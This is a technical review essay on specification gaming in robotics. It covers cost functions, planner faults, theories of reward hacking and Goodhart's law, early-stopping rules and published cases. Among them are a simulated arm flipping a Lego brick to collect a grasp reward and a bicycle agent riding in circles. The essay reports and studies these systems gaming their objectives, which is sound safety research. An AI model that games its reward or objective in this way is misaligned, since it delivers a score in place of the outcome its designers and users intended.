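# Specification gaming and proxy objectives in robotics, and how editing the cost function can repair them

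## Objectives, planners and the gap between what is written and what is wanted

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a written objective without achieving the result its author intended. In robotics the written objective is usually a cost function, a formula that gives every candidate motion a number. A planner is any procedure that searches for behaviour with a good score, which here means a low cost. Because the planner uses only the formula, a robot can minimise its cost and still spill a mug of coffee if the formula leaves out that the coffee should stay in the mug. Engineers often respond with a cost-function edit, which means adding a term, changing a weight, inserting a sub-goal or imposing a constraint. Whether the edit works depends on why the robot misbehaved, and a bad objective is only one possible reason.

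### From a formula to a motion

Planning and control engineers minimise cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two differ only by a minus sign. A flaw in a reward function is therefore also a flaw in the matching cost function.

Most cost functions are weighted sums. Each term measures a feature, which is some property of the behaviour such as path length or closeness to an obstacle, and a weight fixes how much that feature counts. For a trajectory ξ, one sequence of states and actions, the cost is

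C(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

where the φs are features and the ws are weights. Many features are themselves sums over time. *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* (2018) gives a simple one for a robot arm: write the trajectory as a list of waypoints, square the difference between each waypoint and the next, and add up the squares. Roundabout paths then cost more than direct ones.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee from a counter to a table. One route passes under a shelf, is 1.0 metre long and tips the mug by 60 degrees. The other goes round the shelf, is 1.4 metres long and keeps the mug upright. If the cost function counts only metres, the planner picks the first route because it is shorter. Adding a tilt feature with a weight of 0.01 per degree raises the first route's cost to 1.6, so the planner picks the second. With a weight of 0.005, the first route's cost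 is only 1.3, so the arm still takes it and spills the coffee, even though the cost function now includes tilt.

Real objectives have more terms. *MR-STORM* (2026), a controller for several robot arms, adds up costs for reaching the goal, stopping safely, staying within joint limits, avoiding awkward arm poses and avoiding collisions. *HORIZON* (2026) lists 14 reward terms for a legged robot. The heaviest weight, −5.0, penalises straying from a target body height, and the lightest, −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, penalises joint acceleration. A term with such a small weight can still matter, because features come in very different units. Terms also conflict. In *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020), a distance cost pushes the arm away from the person beside it while a visibility cost pulls it closer, and the weights determine where it ends up.

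### How planners search

Trajectory optimisation repeatedly adjusts a complete candidate trajectory to lower its cost, subject to constraints such as reaching the goal without a collision. It usually stops when no small change lowers the cost further. The result can be a local minimum, a trajectory that is better than all its near neighbours but worse than some quite different one. *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) gives local minima as one reason the technique had limited success in motion planning.

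Model-predictive control plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again. *Reactive Motion Generation With Particle-Based Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a version that uses sampling. At each time step, the controller samples a batch of possible control sequences, uses a model of the robot to calculate the cost of each, and combines them into one weighted sequence. It sends only the first command to the robot and keeps the rest as a starting point for the next round. Sampling is useful when the objective is hard to differentiate. *STORM* (2021) points out that gradient-based alternatives need a differentiable cost, which is difficult to provide when objects come into contact.

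Reinforcement learning searches during training. An algorithm tries out behaviour, typically in a simulator, and adjusts a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every state, to increase the expected total reward. After training, the robot only has to apply the policy. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the subject as optimal control for systems whose dynamics are unknown, which helps show how similar the three methods are. They differ in when they search and how much information about the robot they need, but all three take the objective as given.

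### The written objective and the intended one

The intended objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the written or learned formula that stands in for it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the intended objective. This assumption is convenient for one designer with one task, but less reliable when several people have a stake in what the robot does.

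*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and most later work uses this definition. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example. People want a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the robot's reward penalises visible clutter, so the robot could raise its reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards.

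Many papers call specification gaming "reward hacking", but usage varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what happens during training and studies "specification gaming" in deployment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) separates reward hacking from negative side effects, in which the robot harms something important that the designer left out of the objective.

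Better planners do not close the gap between the written objective and the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a proxy that worked with one planner can fail with a better one.

### Four faults that look alike

An observer across the kitchen sees only that the coffee did not reach the table. At least four different faults could explain the failure.

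The objective may be wrong. For example, if it counts path length but ignores tilt, the arm takes the short route under the shelf, even though that route involves more tilt. Adding a tilt term with enough weight corrects the fault directly by changing which route has the lowest cost.

A robot can also fail when the objective is fine but the search gets stuck. If a tall cereal box stands between the arm and the table, and every small movement around it increases the distance to the goal, the arm hovers in front of the box. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in one simulated setting. Their robot moved between two household objects under a sampling-based controller that looked 30 time steps ahead and minimised straight-line distance to the goal. It failed on 6.4% of the tasks. In the hard cases,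 the robot had to take several steps that raised the cost before the cost could fall again.

An edit can help here even though the goal was right. Sharma and colleagues switched off the goal cost, added a temporary sub-goal, and restored the original cost once the robot reached it. The edit guided the search, and a planner that looked further ahead might not have needed it. This fault is also harder to distinguish from the first than it looks. Sharma and colleagues observe that an ideal cost would capture the true remaining cost of reaching the goal, which straight-line distance only approximates, so one could equally blame the distance term for being a poor proxy.

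A third possibility is that the planner's model is wrong. The model is for an empty mug, but the full one is heavier, so the arm sags and the mug clips the shelf. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter for racing drones. One controller tracked a precomputed fastest trajectory. From 50 random starting positions, it completed the course 44% of the time in a simulator built on the simple drone model used for planning, but never in one with more realistic aerodynamics. The completion rate of a second controller, which could adjust its timing along a path, dropped from 76% to 20%.

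The usual fix for an inaccurate model is to correct the model itself. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy in simulation, running it on the hardware, correcting what the simulator got wrong and training again. Editing the planning problem instead can only add a margin for error. Song and colleagues report that an earlier team kept the fastest-trajectory controller in the air by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every flight then succeeded, but laps took 6.12 seconds, compared with an average of 5.35 for a learned policy.

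Last, perception may give the objective wrong values. The arm's depth camera does not detect a glass jug, so the collision term is zero where the jug stands and the arm drives the mug into it. Raising the weight on collisions does not help, since any weight times zero is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of failure in their main example. A designer trains a terrain classifier on grass and dirt and writes a reward that depends on its output. The robot then meets lava, the classifier outputs a meaningless label, and the reward for crossing becomes arbitrary. The designer had also never thought of lava, but adding a lava penalty would not fix the problem unless the robot could detect lava. A cruder edit, such as making the robot stay well away from anything unfamiliar, might work if the robot can tell what is unfamiliar.

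These categories are meant to be practical, and others draw them differently. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they class a policy that exploits a simulator bug as specification gaming, whereas an engineer might say the simulator was wrong. Goal misgeneralisation is a further failure, specific to learned policies, in which the policy pursues a goal other than the one its training objective encoded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats it as a separate body of work from reward hacking.

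The lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, by Stanford machine-learning researcher Ng, give engineers a test for telling the faults apart. The example is an autonomous helicopter whose controller, trained in simulation to minimise squared distance from a desired position, flies much worse than a human pilot.

1. If the controller flies well in simulation and badly in the air, the simulator is at fault.
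2. Otherwise, score the human pilot's flying with the same cost function. If the pilot's cost is lower than the controller's, the search is at fault, because a better answer existed and the algorithm missed it.
3. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, and the pilot still flies better, the cost function is at fault. It ranks the worse flight at least as high as the better one.

The test needs someone who can do the task well and a way to record how they did it. It also finds only one fault at a time. If a pilot achieves a lower cost than the controller, the search fell short, but the cost function may also be wrong. The test has no separate step for perception, either. Simulators often give the controller its exact position, so a bad sensor would also produce good simulated flights and bad real ones, and engineers would wrongly blame the simulator at step 1. Ng's slides fill this gap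 with a second technique, replacing each component's output with the correct answer and measuring how much the whole system improves. In his made-up face-recognition example, perfect background removal raises accuracy from 85% to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, so the detector is the better component to work on.

### Why people write proxies at all

Designers can't simply replace a proxy with the intended objective, because for most tasks nobody knows how to write that objective down. According to Knox and colleagues, a full objective for driving would have to include progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Someone would then have to put a number on each and combine them. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and neighbours would weigh them differently, and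 Knox and colleagues found no established method for checking how well a candidate formula fits those interests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. Designers therefore simplify by dropping features or ignoring differences between them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a toy cleaning robot to show that either shortcut can be harmless or harmful, depending on the numbers.

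Some goals are hard to measure even when the designer has only a few. A designer might want an arm to move hesitantly, which is one of the styles that *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* tries to capture. No sensor measures hesitancy, so any formula for it has to use quantities that the robot can compute. The tidying robot has the same problem, because a camera can count objects on the floor but cannot check whether things are where their owner wants them.

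Other proxies exist to help the planner. A reward that arrives only when the task is complete gives a learning algorithm almost no feedback along the way, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that an agent often needs denser rewards to discover such a goal within a practical training budget. Designers therefore reward intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding staying near the lane centre or penalising lane changes. They acknowledge that this classification is partly subjective. A lane-change penalty is risky because it also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

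Designers probably also include some reward terms out of habit. Reward functions for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, according to Seo and colleagues, who trained two models of humanoid robot to walk over rough ground with fewer than 10. Their shorter list still includes proxies, such as a term for foot height and a penalty for straying from a default pose.

In drone racing, the intended objective is simply minimum time, but engineers could not use it directly because planning a time-optimal trajectory with the full dynamics took hours. Song and colleagues therefore compared three objectives that they call proxies. The first controller minimised deviation from the precomputed trajectory. The second traded progress along a path against distance from it. The third, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, received a reward at each step equal to the distance it had closed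 to the next gate minus 0.01 times its rotation rate. It also lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing.

Song and colleagues then separated the effects of the proxy and the planner. Model-predictive control tracked the trajectory better than reinforcement learning when both minimised the trajectory-tracking cost. They also used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm to train one policy on tracking and another on gate progress. Both policies flew the course in the simple simulator, but only the gate-progress policy got through every gate with realistic aerodynamics. In this comparison, which covered a single task in simulation, the choice of proxy mattered more than the choice of planner.

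## What theory says about optimising a proxy

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a room, and its planner can choose between three routes. Its written cost is 1 per metre travelled plus 2 per metre of carpet. The intended cost adds an unwritten penalty of 20 for every vase the robot breaks.

| Route | What the robot does | Written cost | Intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Travels 10 m and breaks a vase | 10 | 30 |
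| B | Travels 14 m | 14 | 14 |
| C | Travels 11 m, including 3 m of carpet | 17 | 17 |

The planner picks A because A has the lowest written cost. Its regret is how much worse A is than the best available choice under the intended objective, which is 30 − 14 = 16. A weaker planner that never finds A picks B and has no regret.

The written cost is correct for routes B and C, so an engineer who tested only those routes would find nothing wrong. A vase penalty would help only if it were more than 4, just as the tilt weight for the coffee-carrying arm had to be large enough.

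Theorists have tried to work out when optimising a proxy must go wrong, since a single example shows only that it can. Their answers depend heavily on assumptions that many robots violate.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes a world with L attributes, and a person wants more of each. For a household robot, these might be fast deliveries, clean floors and intact ornaments. The attributes draw on limited resources such as time or space, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person's utility depends on all L attributes, but the proxy depends on only some.

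Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute ended above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy score, so the robot had not finished optimising.

Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the damage with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best split is 5 each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and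 reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot of the example, utility rises, levels off and then falls. They report that optimising any pair of proxy attributes eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level. For every utility level, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The main case that satisfies the condition is diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses, with the benefit eventually shrinking towards zero. Sacrificing clean floors for faster deliveries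 may be worthwhile at first, but eventually the extra speed is worth almost nothing and the floors are filthy. The result holds for any algorithm that keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value.

Several of these assumptions don't hold for the delivery robot. A vase can break only once, so the loss is capped at 20 per vase. The robot also stops optimising once it has delivered the parcel. Minimising distance conflicts with protecting the vase only because the vase stands on the shortest route. If someone moved the vase to a shelf, leaving it out of the formula would do no harm.

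There may also be no diminishing returns. Suppose a person values speed at 2 per unit and tidiness at 1, and a unit of either always uses the same amount of a shared resource. Giving up tidiness for speed is then always worthwhile, so a proxy that counts only speed leads to the right result. Robot objectives are often weighted sums, so this case is more realistic than it sounds, although the features themselves may be nonlinear. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which way optimisation pushes omitted attributes than of how much harm a particular robot will do.

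A proxy can include every relevant attribute and still fail if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent whose objective includes the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. It can buy cheap ingredients for many meals or expensive ones for fewer. For some weightings, the agent's best choice is to sacrifice satisfaction completely. The result shows only that such weightings exist, not how likely an ordinary mistake is to produce one. The delivery robot with a penalty of 3 per vase is a small example of the same problem.

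Proxies can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive more reward. If the proxy gives a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay there and collect an average of M/20, which is more than it would average by going for the terminal goal, so it never moves on. Reward shaping carries a similar risk, but the example depends on the agent being able to collect the small reward indefinitely, so a reward that the robot can collect only once per delivery would not create this trap.

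### When two objectives can never disagree

Instead of asking how bad a proxy can get, one can ask whether any proxy is completely safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* makes this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under one objective and J₂(π) for its expected total under another. The two objectives are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

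J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two objectives are hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the objectives are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a better proxy score can never make the intended result worse. The delivery robot's written and intended costs are hackable on the set {A, B, C}, because they rank A and B in opposite orders, but unhackable on {B, C}.

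The paper's toy cleaning robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. If the attic is instead worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that values each room at 1 causes no reversal. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

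The main theorem covers robots that may choose their actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region with some volume in the space of action probabilities. If two objectives are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. A simplified proxy that is still useful will therefore misrank some policies.

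The delivery robot shows why randomness matters so much. Suppose its written cost were a cruder one that assigns 1 to breaking the vase and 0 to everything else. Route A would then have a cost of 1, and B and C would each have a cost of 0. This proxy ignores the difference between B and C but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable on the three routes. If the robot instead takes B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, its expected intended cost is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 30 = 15.6, which is better than C's 17. Its expected crude cost is 0.1, which is worse than C's 0, so the proxy ranks this random policy and C in the wrong order.

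The general reason is geometric. Each policy can be described by its visit counts, which record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so policies with equal reward lie on the same plane, and the planes for different reward levels are parallel. If a second objective's planes are tilted differently, then from any point inside a region with volume, moving in some direction raises one objective and lowers the other. Only objectives whose planes face exactly the same way avoid this.

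The theorem applies even if we exclude bad policies, which a competent planner would not choose. It covers the set of all policies that score within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, because the set has volume. It also covers nearly deterministic policies that retain a little randomness.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that for any objective and any finite list, a different but unhackable objective exists. The proof gradually changes the original objective towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie just before the reversal, and an objective that replaces a strict preference with a tie is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one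 straight line. The visit counts of two policies always do. A proxy for choosing between two policies can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, so no useful simplification is possible.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set containing only the best policy under that reward and a reference policy, a known and tolerable way of behaving used for comparison. This guarantee can still be valuable because it means the repaired reward and the true reward cannot rank those two policies in opposite orders, but it does not cover any other policies.

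The definition is also very strict. With the crude vase cost, a planner would choose B or C, with a regret of at most 3, but the objective still counts as hackable because of a random mixture that the planner would never select. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges this weakness and adds that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes another.

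It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to robots. It assumes finitely many states, but joint angles and velocities vary continuously. The impossibility result does not apply to a planner that chooses from a library of 50 stored paths, because the planner has only finitely many options. A neural-network policy can represent infinitely many behaviours, but in a large state space it may have far too few parameters to produce every combination of action probabilities. The set of policies it can represent then has no volume in the sense the theorem requires, so the theorem does not settle such cases.

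### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms it covers.

The **regressional** variant occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects favourable noise. Suppose a robot scores possible grasps, and true quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The highest-scoring grasp still has the highest expected quality, but a grasp with a score of 4 has an expected quality of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian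 statistics can correct for the noise.

In the **extremal** case, optimisation moves the system into unfamiliar conditions where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A designer may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently beyond some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. The delivery robot's failure is another example. The written cost matches the intended cost on every route without a vase, but optimisation leads the robot to the one route where the two costs differ.

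A **causal** failure occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. If a teacher changes a pupil's grades, the pupil doesn't learn any more. A delivery robot could lower its carpet reading by tilting its floor sensor upwards, without avoiding any carpet. Knowing the original correlation perfectly would not prevent this failure, because the robot's own action changes the correlation.

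In the **adversarial** case, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly apocryphal, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. For a robot, the other agent might be a pedestrian who has learned that the robot always gives way and steps in front of it to get past.

These categories overlap, and not everyone finds them useful. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The robotics cases support the first objection. A planner that exploits a faulty cost function has no goal apart from the one the designer wrote, even though it can look like an adversary. Its failures usually fit the extremal or causal category, so the designer can check more specifically whether the objective still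 works in unusual conditions and whether the robot can affect its own measurements.

The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this error, the discrepancy between a goal and its measure, as optimisation becomes extreme. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises their results, optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier by comparison.

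If a simulator's scores are always within a few per cent of the truth, a wider search mostly finds better motions. If the scores are usually accurate but an impossible motion very occasionally gets an enormous one, a search through a hundred candidates will probably miss the fault, but a search through a hundred million may find it, and the impossible motion will then outscore every real one. Engineers can learn little about which kind of simulator they have from its average accuracy on ordinary motions.

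*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier analysis's assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This matters in robotics because robot errors are often related to the goal. If a depth camera cannot detect glass, for example, the errors occur on exactly the paths that lead to broken glass. Engineers still have to find out what their errors look like in the tail, where they have the least data.

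### Why performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. In a finite environment, all the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each objective is a direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the intended one measures how different the two objectives are. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

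Suppose a walker in a large room is meant to go north, but the written instruction rewards progress north-east, 45 degrees away from the intended direction. In the middle of the room, the walker heads north-east, which also means progress north. Eventually it reaches a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. Following the wall to the right keeps raising the proxy score, because the walker gains more ground to the east than it loses to the north, but it lowers the intended score.

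The walls represent the limits on what policies can achieve. If the angle between the proxy and the intended objective is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls, optimising the proxy always improves the intended result at first. Each wall the path then meets deflects it, and the intended result may begin to decline. The proxy also improves more slowly along the path, and Karwowski and colleagues show that a lower rate of improvement makes a harmful deflection more likely. Some walls are harmless, so stronger optimisation does not always worsen the intended result.

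To see how often declines occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, random environments and tree-shaped ones. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. As they increased the strength of optimisation, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments (30,400 data points in total). This figure counts drops of any size, and the proxies were random blends rather than objectives designed by an engineer, so it is a poor estimate of how often real robot projects will go wrong. It does show that the effect is common even when nobody deliberately constructs it.

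The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping early. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the intended objective. Let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the policies that training produces, with visit counts η₀, η₁, η₂ and so on. Training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] ÷ ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where J is the expected proxy reward and R is the proxy's direction within the solid. The left side is the improvement in proxy reward per unit of movement. The right side is the lowest rate at which the next step is safe for every intended objective within the angle θ. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round for a rule about when to continue, so anyone implementing it should follow the formula.)

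For the walker, θ is 45 degrees and its sine is about 0.71. Walking freely to the north-east gains 1 unit of proxy reward per metre. If the wall runs 20 degrees south of east, it is 65 degrees from north-east, and following it gains only about 0.42 units per metre. This is below 0.71, so the walker stops before losing any progress north.

The rule is cautious because it does not use the direction of the error. Suppose the wall instead ran 20 degrees west of north. Following it would be excellent for the person who wants to go north, but the proxy would again improve by 0.42 per metre and the rule would stop the walker. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The cliff-walking tasks were at the high end and the random environments at the low end, where the median loss was close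 to zero.

Karwowski and colleagues also show how to optimise the worst case directly. Maximising the lowest reward across all intended objectives within the angle θ of the proxy is equivalent to maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the part of the visit counts perpendicular to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly rewrites a robust training objective as an ordinary one with a regularisation term.

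The stopping rule is hard to use on a robot because visit counts in a large environment take a lot of work to estimate, and the estimates are noisy. Setting the designer's limit on θ is a bigger obstacle, because early stopping can do as badly as unrestricted optimisation if the true angle is larger than that limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by asking experts to judge behaviour, but an expert who has never seen the delivery robot take route A may judge the written cost to be perfect. An expert who has seen it can add vases to the written cost instead of estimating the angle.

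The rule also needs a sequence of gradually changing policies. Reinforcement learning produces one, but a planner that compares three complete routes has no intermediate policy to stop at. The true reward can also peak more than once along the path. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or turns once as optimisation gets stronger. But a robot's training path can meet one wall after another, so an engineer who sees performance drop cannot assume that it will keep dropping.

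### Limiting what the planner can reach

The weak delivery planner did better because it never found route A. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* generalises this idea as Goldilocks' Law. The paper measures in bits how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. Unless this amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than the best policy available without the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising even a proxy with little information can do better than that policy.

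A delivery robot with three routes is on the limited side of this line, but the result gives no practical way to find the line. A weaker planner is also not necessarily safer. One that missed B instead of A would still break the vase. Limiting capability works when it removes the behaviour that the proxy overrates, but a designer who doesn't know which behaviour that is can't rely on a weaker search to miss it.

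*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the idea of hackability to a planner's model of the world. Two models are exploitable if, with the reward fixed, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that exploitability is unavoidable for almost any two different models when the set of policies has volume. Even a short finite list of policies does not guarantee that a useful unexploitable model exists, although the equivalent guarantee holds for rewards. When the coffee-carrying arm planned for an empty mug and clipped the shelf, its model, rather than its objective, made a bad motion look good.

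The paper then asks how far ahead a planner can look if small reversals are acceptable. Suppose the reward per step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions of the next state, measured as the amount of probability they place differently. Let ε be the largest acceptable reversal, so that the models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. The longest safe horizon is

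H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon H here is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate raises H only to 101 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the accuracy.

Robots often fail the formula's test for reasons that have little to do with safety, because the formula measures differences in probability and ignores distance. If one model predicts with certainty that a gripper will land in one cell of a grid and the other predicts the neighbouring cell, δ is 1, the largest possible value, even if the cells are a millimetre apart. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε steps. Short horizons can also leave a controller stuck, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted agents suffered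 less from Goodhart's law, but short-sightedness also limits what a robot can achieve with a correct objective.

Sometimes the designer can limit the error instead. If the written cost is always within ε of the intended cost on every route the planner could choose, regret cannot exceed 2ε. This is because the chosen route's intended cost is at most ε above its written cost, which is no higher than the best route's written cost, which is at most ε above the best route's intended cost. When the written cost can only be too low, as with a forgotten penalty, the limit is ε. In a room with one vase worth 20, the delivery robot's regret is therefore at most 20, and its actual regret is 16.

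This argument does not depend on assumptions about diminishing returns, random policies or the planner's strength, but it does need a limit on the error that covers every available route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Tests on routes B and C would put the delivery robot's error at zero, while counting the vases in the room would put it at 20.

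## Reported cases and controlled tests of faulty objectives

Researchers have published dozens of cases in which a robot, usually a simulated one, scored well on an objective without doing what its designers wanted. Most accounts are short, often a few lines in a paper about something else. They show which part of the objective failed and sometimes how the designers changed it. Many of the best-known cases are from 2020 or earlier, so they describe past robots better than current ones. In controlled tests, researchers write faulty objectives on purpose and vary how strongly a system optimises them.

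### Rewards for partial progress

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. When they added a reward of 0.25 for grasping the brick, the arm slowly learned to grasp. A further reward for reaching the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared its destination.

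In the published version of their grasping reward, Popov and colleagues count a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that it can only get there if the arm is holding it. An earlier version measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the arm flipped the brick over to collect the reward. Krakovna and colleagues, who retell the case, identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down, even if the arm doesn't lift it.

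Popov and colleagues do not describe how they corrected the reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Each condition rules out a way of scoring without stacking, but the designer has to think of the condition.

Two other versions of the reward failed differently. In one, the arm learned a grip that held the brick but was useless for stacking. In the other, it never stacked the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. With the published weights, stacking is still worthwhile, because the arm loses at most 0.5 per time step for a few steps and then earns 1 per step. If the faulty version had similar weights, stacking was still the best-scoring behaviour, and the fault was in the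 search that failed to find it.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid using the intermediate rewards. They ran an existing stacking controller for a random number of steps and started the new policy from that point, so some attempts began with the task almost finished. The simple reward for a finished stack was then enough, and every training run produced a robust policy within a million time steps. This method avoids the flipped brick, but it needs a demonstrator or controller that can already do the task.

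Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the usual account, the agent at first earned reward for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

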